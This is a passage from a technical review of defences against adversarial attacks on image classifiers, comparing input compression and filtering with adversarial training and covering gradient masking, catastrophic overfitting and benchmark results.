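Das and colleagues tested JPEG on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success rate fell most steeply at quality 100, the mildest setting, and they conclude that a minimal perturbation is easy to remove. Because quality 100 barely changes the fine patterns, they suspect that DeepFool works mainly through the colour channels, which JPEG shrinks at every quality. Rounding may also have contributed, because the DeepFool perturbations that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 had a root-mean-square size of about one level, and rounding each pixel to a whole level can change it by a similar amount.

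In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, a short follow-up to their main paper, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) applied a 2 × 2 median filter to images from three Carlini-Wagner attacks. The untargeted attacks had reduced accuracy to zero, and the filter restored it to between 82% and 94% on MNIST and between 66% and 71% on a CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy was only 78%. They argue that these attacks are easy to undo because they change the image as little as possible, which is also why they are considered strong.

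That advantage shrinks when the attacker wants the model to make more confident mistakes. In the short paper, which left the attacks at their default settings, the filter restored 88% of the MNIST images from the L2 attack aimed at the next class. In the main paper, Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks for this, and the filter restored only 51% against the same attack and choice of target.

The main paper also allows a comparison with FGSM and BIM. The figures below are accuracies on 100 attacked images that the network had classified correctly when clean, except for the last row, which gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

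| | CIFAR-10, no filter | 4 bits | 2 × 2 median | ImageNet, no filter | 4 bits | 2 × 2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15% | 21% | 38% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| BIM | 8% | 29% | 56% | 0% | 4% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 2% | 72% | 83% | 11% | 44% | 72% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, next | 0% | 84% | 87% | 10% | 84% | 81% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞, next | 0% | 69% | 84% | 0% | 66% | 75% |
| Clean images | 94.8% | 93.1% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 68.0% | 65.4% |

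On CIFAR-10, both filters restored most of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images but few of the FGSM ones, which is about the strongest evidence there is for the rule of thumb. The FGSM result under four-bit rounding also fits the calculation above, in which the average shift remains after rounding.

Xu and colleagues use the filters to detect attacks, and do not recommend either one as a defence by itself. They compare the network's output before and after filtering and reject the image if the two differ too much. Detection follows a similar pattern, as their best combination of filters on CIFAR-10 caught every successful Carlini-Wagner L2 image and 77% of the DeepFool images, but only 55% of the BIM images and 21% of the FGSM ones, with a false alarm rate of around 5%.

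### Matching the compression to the perturbation

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested JPEG compression at quality 75 against FGSM on the whole ImageNet validation set. The network, OverFeat, had a clean accuracy of 58%. At ε = 1, FGSM cut this to 23% and compression raised it to 48%. At ε = 5, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and at ε = 10 from 9% to 17%. (They standardised the images before attacking them, so these values of ε may not be pixel levels.) They conclude that JPEG can reverse small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones.

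They also tested whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. For each attacked image at ε = 1, they took the changes that JPEG had made, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so JPEG does not undo FGSM merely by disturbing the pixels. Their explanation is that attacks push an image away from the kind of image JPEG produces, and that compression pulls it back. But if compression simply projected images back, it would remove a perturbation at right angles to the JPEG images whatever its size, and they acknowledge that it did not remove the larger ones. The results fit better with rounding, which removes only changes below a threshold.

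A later experiment suggests that quality 75 was too mild for the larger perturbations. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and compressed the attacked images to four fixed levels of distortion. They give the distortion in decibels, which can be converted to a root-mean-square difference between the attacked image and its compressed version.

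| JPEG distortion, in levels | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | BIM, ε = 15 | FGSM, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 1.6% | 26.6% |
| 7 | 36.9% | 26.0% | 3.1% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 50.2% | 31.9% | 22.9% | 28.3% |
| 14 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| 18 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 39.3% | 36.1% |

Accuracy peaks further down the table as ε grows, because to restore the original image, the compressor has to change the attacked one by as much as the attacker did. If it may alter the image by only seven levels on average, it can't remove a perturbation of ten or fifteen, and will keep most of it as image detail. But with too much compression, the damage to the picture outweighs the benefit.

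JPEG2000, a newer format that uses wavelets and has no 8 × 8 blocks, did better still at its strongest setting, about 5 kilobytes per image. Accuracy rose to 63% for FGSM at ε = 5 and 43% at ε = 20. For BIM at ε = 15 it rose from 1.6% to 51%. By the usual labels these are large perturbations, and a defender following the rule of thumb would have retrained the network instead. Aydemir and colleagues do not report accuracy on compressed clean images, however, so any loss of accuracy on them is unknown.

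Räber and colleagues found the same dependence on compression strength in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They used ten-step BIM to attack two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention layers instead of convolutions. The images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes that both networks classified almost perfectly before the attack.

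| Accuracy under BIM, ε = 8 | Quality 95 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 82% | 96% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| ViT | 1% | 3% | 16% | 56% | 93% | 91% |

The best setting depends on both the network and the attack. At quality 25, both networks classified more than 99% of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images correctly, so the size of the perturbation seems to matter a great deal for the ViT but hardly at all for ResNet-50. The authors suggest that the minimum-norm attacks were easier to undo because their perturbations are minimal.

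The same contrast appears on the full ImageNet validation set. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran a PGD attack that did not account for the compression. With JPEG, ResNet-50 was 70% accurate on clean images, 66% at ε = 4 and 49% at ε = 16. The ViT's accuracy for the same three cases was 75%, 37% and under 2%.

Many comparisons still use mild settings. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* chose JPEG quality 75 and three bits in 2017, and *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) used both again as baselines. Judging by the ViT results, a study that tries JPEG only at quality 75 may report 3% where quality 10 would have given 93%. Compression strength also mattered for *DRIFT* (2026), an attack that fools robot controllers with an adversarial patch. The attack remained largely effective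 on two of the four sets of tasks at quality 75 or above, but its success rate dropped to between 0% and 12% on three of the four below about 50 or 60.

### Size or fine tuning

The size of the perturbations could explain these results, which is the assumption behind the rule of thumb. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that iterative attacks fit each pixel's change to the exact values of the others, so almost any disturbance spoils the fit.

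Perturbation size affects the destruction rate, at least for FGSM. In the photo experiment, the rate rose from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 61.1% at ε = 2. Only the scale of the perturbation changed, because FGSM gives the same pattern of signs at every ε.

Perturbation size doesn't explain why BIM lost its effect more often than FGSM at the same ε. BIM's perturbations are somewhat smaller, but not by enough to account for the difference. At ε = 16, BIM takes 20 steps of one level. Even if the sign at every pixel had been random at each step, the root-mean-square change would have been about √20, or 4.5 levels, more than twice the size of an FGSM perturbation at ε = 2. Yet in the prefiltered case, photographing the images undid 60.0% of the BIM attacks at ε = 16 and only 49.5% of the FGSM attacks at ε = 2.

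Differences between the images in the FGSM and BIM sets can't account for destruction rates as far apart as 5% and 60%. FGSM fools the network on fewer images, and those may be ones it would also get wrong in a photograph without any attack. The clean photographs show some sign of this, but the effect is much smaller. In the prefiltered sets at ε = 16, the network recognised 82% of the clean photographs in the FGSM set and 93% in the BIM set, a difference of 11 points.

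In the prefiltered results, confident mistakes were harder to undo for FGSM, as one would expect (5.1% at ε = 16, against 12.5% for randomly chosen images), but easier to undo for BIM (60.0% against 40.4%). Kurakin and colleagues infer that iterative attacks reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels, which photographing the image destroys.

Adding random noise leaves the full perturbation in the image, so where noise restores the correct label, it too must work by some means other than erasing a small change. It may disrupt how the changes to different pixels fit together, or push an image that lies just past the decision boundary back across it. Neither seems to happen easily with FGSM, judging by the experiment in which Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled the pixel changes made by JPEG compression and got worse results.

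The compression study by Aydemir and colleagues also fits, after adjusting for how many images each attack had fooled. If clean accuracy was about 78%, as Kurakin and colleagues measured for Inception v3, the strongest JPEG2000 setting recovered about 65% of the accuracy lost to BIM at ε = 15, compared with 52% for FGSM at ε = 10 and 31% at ε = 20.

In the ImageNet experiments of Xu and colleagues, BIM had half of FGSM's perturbation budget, so on either explanation its images should have been much easier to restore. However, the median filter restored 28% of them against 22% for FGSM, and four-bit rounding worked no better on BIM than on FGSM. Confidence may be part of the reason, as the network was 99.7% confident in its mistakes on the BIM images and 64% on the FGSM ones. But this is hard to reconcile with the photo experiment, in which the BIM images that were misclassified with high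 confidence were the fragile ones.

Perturbation size doesn't explain the Carlini-Wagner L∞ results in the same tests either. On ImageNet, the version aimed at the least likely class made larger perturbations than BIM by both L2 and L∞, yet the median filter restored 81% of its images. The likelier reason seems to be that its perturbations are finely tuned, perhaps because steering an image to one particular distant class takes a more exact pattern than moving it away from the right one. The attack on the least likely class was also the most fragile at every budget in the photo experiment.

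On balance, perturbation size is a good guide to how strongly a defender must transform the images from a given attack, but it doesn't reliably predict which attacks a transformation will undo. BIM at ε = 16 makes large perturbations, yet photographing or strongly compressing the images reverses the attack about half the time.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Every transformation discards some information that the classifier could have used, and the resulting loss of accuracy varies widely. One-bit rounding lowered MNIST accuracy from 99.4% to 99.3%. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, four-bit rounding lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and a 3 × 3 median filter lowered it by almost eight. In *Keep It Real*, one pass of JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.6% to 71.5%.

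The 2 × 2 median filter lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images by 5.5 percentage points. Its gain against the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack was large enough to offset that loss if about 6% of the inputs were adversarial. The gain against FGSM was smaller, so about 20% of the inputs would have to be adversarial to offset the loss.

Filtering lowers accuracy partly because the network never saw filtered images during training, and the remedy is to train it on them. Das and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network on compressed images, lowering the quality from 100 to 20 in steps of 10 and starting each network from the weights of the one before. They call this "vaccinating" the network. Each version did best on images of about the quality it had trained on. The network trained at quality 20 was the best of the nine on images of quality 20 and the worst on those of quality 100.

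They then let all nine networks vote on nine compressed copies of each image, 81 votes in total.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, original network | CIFAR-10, 81 votes | Traffic signs, original network | Traffic signs, 81 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.9% | 83.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| FGSM | 29.0% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 91.7% |

Clean accuracy didn't drop. DeepFool was still easier to undo than FGSM, especially on the traffic signs, where FGSM had a budget of about 20 levels compared with 5 on CIFAR-10.

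*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* likewise found that every transformation it tried on ImageNet worked far better when the network was trained on transformed images. These included JPEG, three-bit rounding and two more elaborate methods, total variance minimisation and image quilting. But the attacked images in that test were made using the original network, so some of the gain may have come from the attacker not having seen the new weights. When the attacker used the retrained networks but still didn't know about the transformation, JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences. An attacker who also knows about the transformation can do even more damage. In *Keep It Real*, such attacks at ε = 8 reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 defended by JPEG to 0.2%.

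The transformation must also be the last step before classification. If a system compresses images on arrival and an attacker can alter them afterwards, the compression does not remove the perturbation. It may even help the attacker, since *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) found that classifiers can be more vulnerable to attacks on images that are already compressed.

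## Retraining the classifier on attacked images

Adversarial training leaves the perturbation in the image and trains the network to classify the image correctly anyway. All the extra computation happens during training, so the retrained network takes no longer to classify an image than before.

### The procedure

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack some or all of them, using the network's current weights.
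3. Replace those images with their attacked versions and keep the original labels.
4. Update the weights once to lower the loss on the mixed batch.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Step 2 has to use the current weights because every update changes the gradients. Perturbations made for earlier weights may no longer fool the network, in which case training on them would achieve little.

The share of attacked images varies. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and attacked versions of each image equal weight. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 images in each batch of 32 and gave each of them 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so attacked images made up about 23% of the loss. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images only, and wrote the task as a min-max problem:

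minimise, over the weights, the average of max loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no attack within the budget can fool the network on it. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The loss an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum, so a low loss under a weak attack is little evidence that the network can resist stronger ones.

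For a smooth loss, Danskin's theorem shows that training on the worst perturbation lowers the maximum loss, even though that perturbation changes with the weights. The defender can hold the perturbation fixed, compute the gradient for the weights as usual, and step downhill. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

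### The margin in the linear case

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the problem for logistic regression, where FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier choose +1 when its score w·x + b is positive. The ordinary loss is

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

The product y(w·x + b) is positive for a correct answer and grows with confidence. FGSM lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is again the sum of the absolute weights. The loss on the attacked image is therefore

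ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

(The 2014 paper prints this formula with y outside the bracket, which is right only for y = +1.)

The attacked image stays on the correct side of the boundary only if y(w·x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖₁. Dividing by ‖w‖₁ shows that y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₁, the image's L∞ distance from the boundary, must be greater than ε. The goal of adversarial training is therefore a boundary more than ε from every training image. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because the attack's effect grows in proportion.

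In the cat-and-dog example from the FGSM section, ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, so ε‖w‖₁ is 0.96 at ε = 8/255. A cat picture with a score of 1 has a fairly low ordinary loss of 0.31. Its loss under attack is 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a 50/50 guess, so adversarial training keeps pushing this picture away from the boundary.

The formula also implies that the classifier should ignore a pixel unless its average brightness in cats and dogs differs by more than 2ε, which is 16 levels when ε = 8. Suppose a pixel is on average only 10 levels brighter in cats than in dogs, and b keeps the boundary midway between the two averages. Each extra unit of weight on this pixel adds 5 levels to the average margin but lets an attacker with ε = 8 subtract 8.

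This loss resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, because the term ε‖w‖₁ penalises large weights. In adversarial training the term is inside ζ, so its effect fades once an image is classified correctly by a wide margin, whereas the weight decay penalty remains. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from training maxout networks on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network with an error of over 5% on the training images.

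### Why it suits attacks with a known budget

A defender who can guess the ε of an FGSM, BIM or PGD attacker can train the network to have a margin of the same size, in the same norm. If the training succeeds, the network correctly classifies every point in the ε-box around an image, so no method of searching the box can find an adversarial example.

Retraining can also work against small perturbations, because a change of two levels falls within an eight-level limit just as a change of eight does. Mądry and colleagues attacked their retrained CIFAR-10 network with 30 steps of PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, at ε = 8. Its accuracy was 46.8%, about the same as the 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

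Retraining can't stop a minimum-norm attacker, who continues until the label changes, but it can force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. Whether the defence has worked then depends on the largest perturbation the tester counts as a successful attack.

### The results of 2014 and 2016

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM-attacked digits. At ε = 0.25, its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. It was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise, because random changes mostly cancel out and give the network little to learn from.

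The average error on clean digits fell from 0.94% for the original network without adversarial training to 0.78% for a larger, adversarially trained network with a stopping rule based on adversarial error.

Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet in 2016. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, using images attacked with one step towards the least likely class. The table gives top-1 accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

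| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% → 77.6% | 30.8% → 73.5% | 27.2% → 74.5% | 29.5% → 73.9% |
| BIM | 78.3% → 77.4% | 31.4% → 30.0% | 26.4% → 23.5% | 25.9% → 23.2% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 78.3% → 77.4% | 23.3% → 29.1% | 1.8% → 3.0% | 0.7% → 1.5% |

The retrained network was almost as accurate against the single-step attack as on clean images, but slightly less accurate than the undefended network against BIM. The targeted version of BIM is a better test, because plain BIM could not reduce even the undefended network's accuracy below about 26%. Targeted BIM reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on images from iterative attacks, but this did not help and lowered accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might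 be necessary.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, accuracy at ε = 8 was 88.7% on attacked images and 76.6% on clean ones, so the attack made the images easier to classify.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" attributes this effect to label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step produces a simple, predictable pattern that depends on that label. In the linear case from 2014, the attacker added one fixed pattern to every 3 and subtracted it from every 7. A flexible enough network can learn to recognise such patterns and work out the label from them. The effect disappeared with single-step attacks that don't use the true label, and with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are presumably more varied.

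Label leaking can make a defence look far better than it is, and a clear sign of it is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. But it can't explain why the network in the table failed against BIM, because that network was trained with an attack that never used the true label.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a network can get a low loss on single-step images either by becoming robust or by changing so that the single-step attack no longer finds the harmful perturbations. Suppose moving an image eight levels in one direction gives a loss of 0.1, and moving it eight levels in the opposite direction gives a loss of 3. If the loss close to the image slopes slightly upwards towards the harmless side, FGSM moves the image that way and misses the harmful perturbation. The training loss is low whether the network is robust or the attack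 misses, so training doesn't favour robustness.

This is gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues found in the 2016 network. A single step reached about 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the retrained network. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients' average length grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so they hadn't vanished, but they had become misleading.

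| Attack on the retrained network, budget of 16 levels | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on a different network, Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| A random half-step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

Attacks caused more errors when they used another network's gradient than when they used the target's own. The last two rows show that a random first step worked better than one along the gradient at the original image. The same problem may have been present in 2014, when the retrained maxout network misclassified 19.6% of images made with the original network's gradient, compared with 17.9% of those made with its own.

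### Training at a single ε

Kurakin and colleagues found that training at one fixed ε makes a network robust only at that ε. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) call this epsilon overfitting. They trained a network on FGSM images at 8/255 until it lost its robustness to PGD, then tested it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. When they stepped against the gradient's sign, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255.

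If the step length is fixed, every attacked training image lies at the same distance from its original. The network can then lower its loss by classifying these attacked images correctly, however it classifies the images between them and the originals.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a new ε for each training image, between 0 and 16 levels, with small values more likely, so their network did about equally well at every ε in the single-step test. But varying ε didn't help against BIM, because a single step of any length still depends on the gradient at the original image.

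### Attacks borrowed from other networks

Gradient masking is possible because the network's weights determine the attacks it trains on. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues generate some of the attacked images using other, pre-trained networks whose weights stay fixed. The network can't weaken these attacks by changing the shape of its own loss function.

At a budget of 16 levels, the worst error rate over 20 attacks made on networks that had played no part in the training was 51.2% for the ordinary Inception v3, 40.8% for the 2016 network, and about 34% after ensemble training. Ensemble training raised the error on clean images from 22.0% to about 24% and took 280 passes through the data instead of 187. A larger network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, in which attackers had no access to the defended networks.

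Ensemble training gave no extra protection against white-box attackers who used several steps or a random first step. Its protection against black-box attackers may also depend on which substitute network they use. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with the 2016 method at ε = 16. It correctly classified 55.8% of BIM images generated using an ordinary network, but only 28.5% of those generated using another network with the same adversarial training. An attacker who guesses the defence can retrain the substitute in the same way.

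Na and colleagues used this result to build a defence called cascade training, which adds BIM images made using an already defended network to the training data. Combined with a penalty that keeps the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images similar, cascade training improved accuracy against iterative attacks but lowered it against single-step ones.

### Training on PGD images

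Mądry and colleagues dealt with gradient masking by training on a stronger attack, PGD. PGD doesn't depend on the gradient at the original image, so a misleading gradient there isn't enough to defeat it. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of two pixel levels each, with ε = 8.

Training on attacked images lowered accuracy on clean images from the 95.2% achieved with ordinary training to 87.3%. Black-box attacks did less damage. The network classified 64.2% of PGD images correctly when they were made using a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0% when they were made using a copy with ordinary training.

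Seven-step PGD needs seven backpropagation passes for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. FGSM training takes about twice as much as usual. PGD training also needs a larger network, because a decision boundary that stays some distance from every image has a more complicated shape. Small networks trained on PGD images assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

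In the same experiments, FGSM training at large ε gave no robustness to PGD. At small ε it was a reasonable substitute for PGD training, because the loss is nearly linear across the box and the two attacks find similar perturbations. A defender can rely less on single-step attacks as ε grows, which is the main reason ε matters when choosing a training method.

PGD training has its own, slower problem, called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy eventually falls on new images while still rising on the training images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found that the effect was worse at larger budgets. Their main network performed best at epoch 108 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They suggest that the network later stops using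 features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, because these also raise the score of the wrong class. Keeping the best version of the network instead of the last one avoids most of the drop in robust accuracy.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training takes much less computation than PGD training, so researchers kept trying to make it work. It often works for a while. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports that FGSM training without early stopping ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ten-step PGD training.

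*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images. Clean and FGSM accuracy both tend to rise, so someone who watches only those will think training is going well. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255.

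| Version of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under PGD during training | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% | 12.6% |
| End of training | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run with more frequent measurements, most of the drop happened within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches around the drop.

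To detect the collapse, a defender has to run a multi-step attack on a few held-out images in every epoch. Pan counts a collapse when accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. Three-step PGD is too weak to detect the collapse, since accuracy under that attack rose to 86% afterwards. Pan attributes this rise to gradient masking, though three steps of 2/255 also can't move a pixel the full 8/255 from its starting point.

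Wong and colleagues checked PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it fell, which saved some of the failed runs. PGD can also be used to check a finished network. If its accuracy is high under FGSM but close to zero under PGD with ten or more steps, it has probably suffered catastrophic overfitting.

### Random starts

The simplest remedy is to move each training image to a random point in the ε-box before taking the FGSM step. Wong and colleagues found that this helped avoid the collapse, but often it only delays it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. The network in the table above also had random starts but collapsed in epoch 13, probably because of its larger ε.

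Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this and concluded that variety isn't the reason. They argue that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, so the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate.

A random start reduces the root-mean-square change per pixel from 8 levels to 6.5, if each pixel starts anywhere between −8 and +8 with equal probability, then moves up 8 levels but stops at +8. Half of the pixels end at +8, and the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Random starts fail at larger budgets because even the shorter perturbation is too large for the linear approximation to hold.

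*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that random starts help the network recover after a collapse has begun. In one experiment, training without random starts switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while the version with random starts collapsed after about 15,000 batches and never recovered. This shows that recovery is enough to make a network robust, but random starts may also help in another way, since their shorter perturbations could make collapses rarer.

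### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, targets the curvature that causes the problem. It compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at a random point in the box and adds a penalty to the loss when they point in different directions. If the gradient hardly changes across the box, one attack step works about as well as many. The drawback is that training has to backpropagate through a backpropagation, because the penalty depends on gradients.

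Teymourian and colleagues found a way to measure alignment with less computation. FGSM training already computes one gradient to make the attacked image and another to update the weights. Extending the second computation back to the pixels adds almost no work and gives a pixel gradient to compare with the first. In one CIFAR-10 run, this measure began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. They use it to adjust the attack's step size during training, and report that this consistently prevented the collapse.

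### Explanations from 2026

By 2026, researchers largely agreed that the training attack stops working during a collapse, but not on what happens inside the network. Pan kept a running average of the network's weights during training, and the averaged network was still robust after the network being trained had collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training doesn't push them back.

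The remedy is to replace the current weights with the average whenever accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Pan combined this reset with a more elaborate single-step method, which collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of the four with it. In one run, however, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced the final robust accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. Four successful runs are also weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifted as well.

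Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that the network develops two pathways, one that responds to the picture and one that responds to the FGSM perturbation. This is close to the most extreme form of label leaking. In support, they found that fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images restored its robustness, though the collapse tended to return. Their explanation is compatible with Pan's, since the drift in the weights could produce the second pathway.

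### Current accuracy and cost

Comparing methods across papers is difficult because the networks, training times and amounts of data differ. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained models with over twenty methods under the same conditions and with no extra data. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. The last row comes from Pan's later paper, which uses the same protocol but four runs.

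| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |
| Single-step method with resets (Pan) | 50.5% | 63 minutes |

Plain FGSM training doesn't score zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images. LIET, a single-step method that removes label information to prevent the collapse, comes within half a percentage point of the best PGD result in little more than a third of the time. GradAlign saves much less time, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger images, it takes longer than PGD training.

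The results behind these averages varied widely between runs. With random starts, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across the three runs, and for a method called ELLE it was 25 points. A defender who uses a fast method should therefore test the trained network itself rather than rely on a published average.

PGD is also too weak to serve as the final test. A method called SSAT had 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao note that the leading entries in public rankings use larger networks and, increasingly, hundreds of millions of generated training images, so the table is useful for comparing training methods but doesn't show the highest accuracy possible.

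*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) improves several existing methods without a stronger attack. It replaces the usual loss on attacked images with an upper bound that includes a quarter of the squared change in the logits. Large changes in the logits increase this bound even when the label stays the same, which seems to make the loss smoother around each image.

Even with the best methods in the table, the network misclassifies about half of the attacked images, though the perturbations are hard to see. The best accuracy on attacked images was about 27% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about 20% on Tiny-ImageNet.

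### Budgets above the trained one

An attacker can use a different perturbation budget from the one the defender trained for. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with PGD at other values of ε. Accuracy at smaller values was at least as high as at the trained budget. On MNIST, it dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

The logistic formula suggests why protection may not extend much beyond ε. Increasing an image's margin past ε still lowers the loss, but by amounts that quickly shrink, so any robustness at 2ε is a by-product of the training.

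MNIST may be an extreme case. Tramèr and colleagues point out that turning every pixel black or white makes an MNIST network about as robust as adversarial training does. A network that had learned to do something similar would resist almost all changes too small to push a pixel across the threshold between black and white, but would fail abruptly once the changes were large enough.

Robustness reported at very large budgets is suspect. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.7 but tested only with FGSM. A perturbation that large can turn every image the same solid grey, so the figure reflects the weakness of the attack.

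Training at a larger ε as a precaution lowers clean accuracy. With random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the best ResNet-18 that Zhao and colleagues trained at 16/255 had a clean accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 77.7% for the one that Pan and Yao trained at 8/255. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but most of the gap is probably due to ε. A pixel that differs by 20 levels between two classes still helps the classifier tell them apart if an attacker can change it by up to 8 levels, but not if the attacker can change it by up to 16.

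## Comparing the two kinds of defence on equal terms

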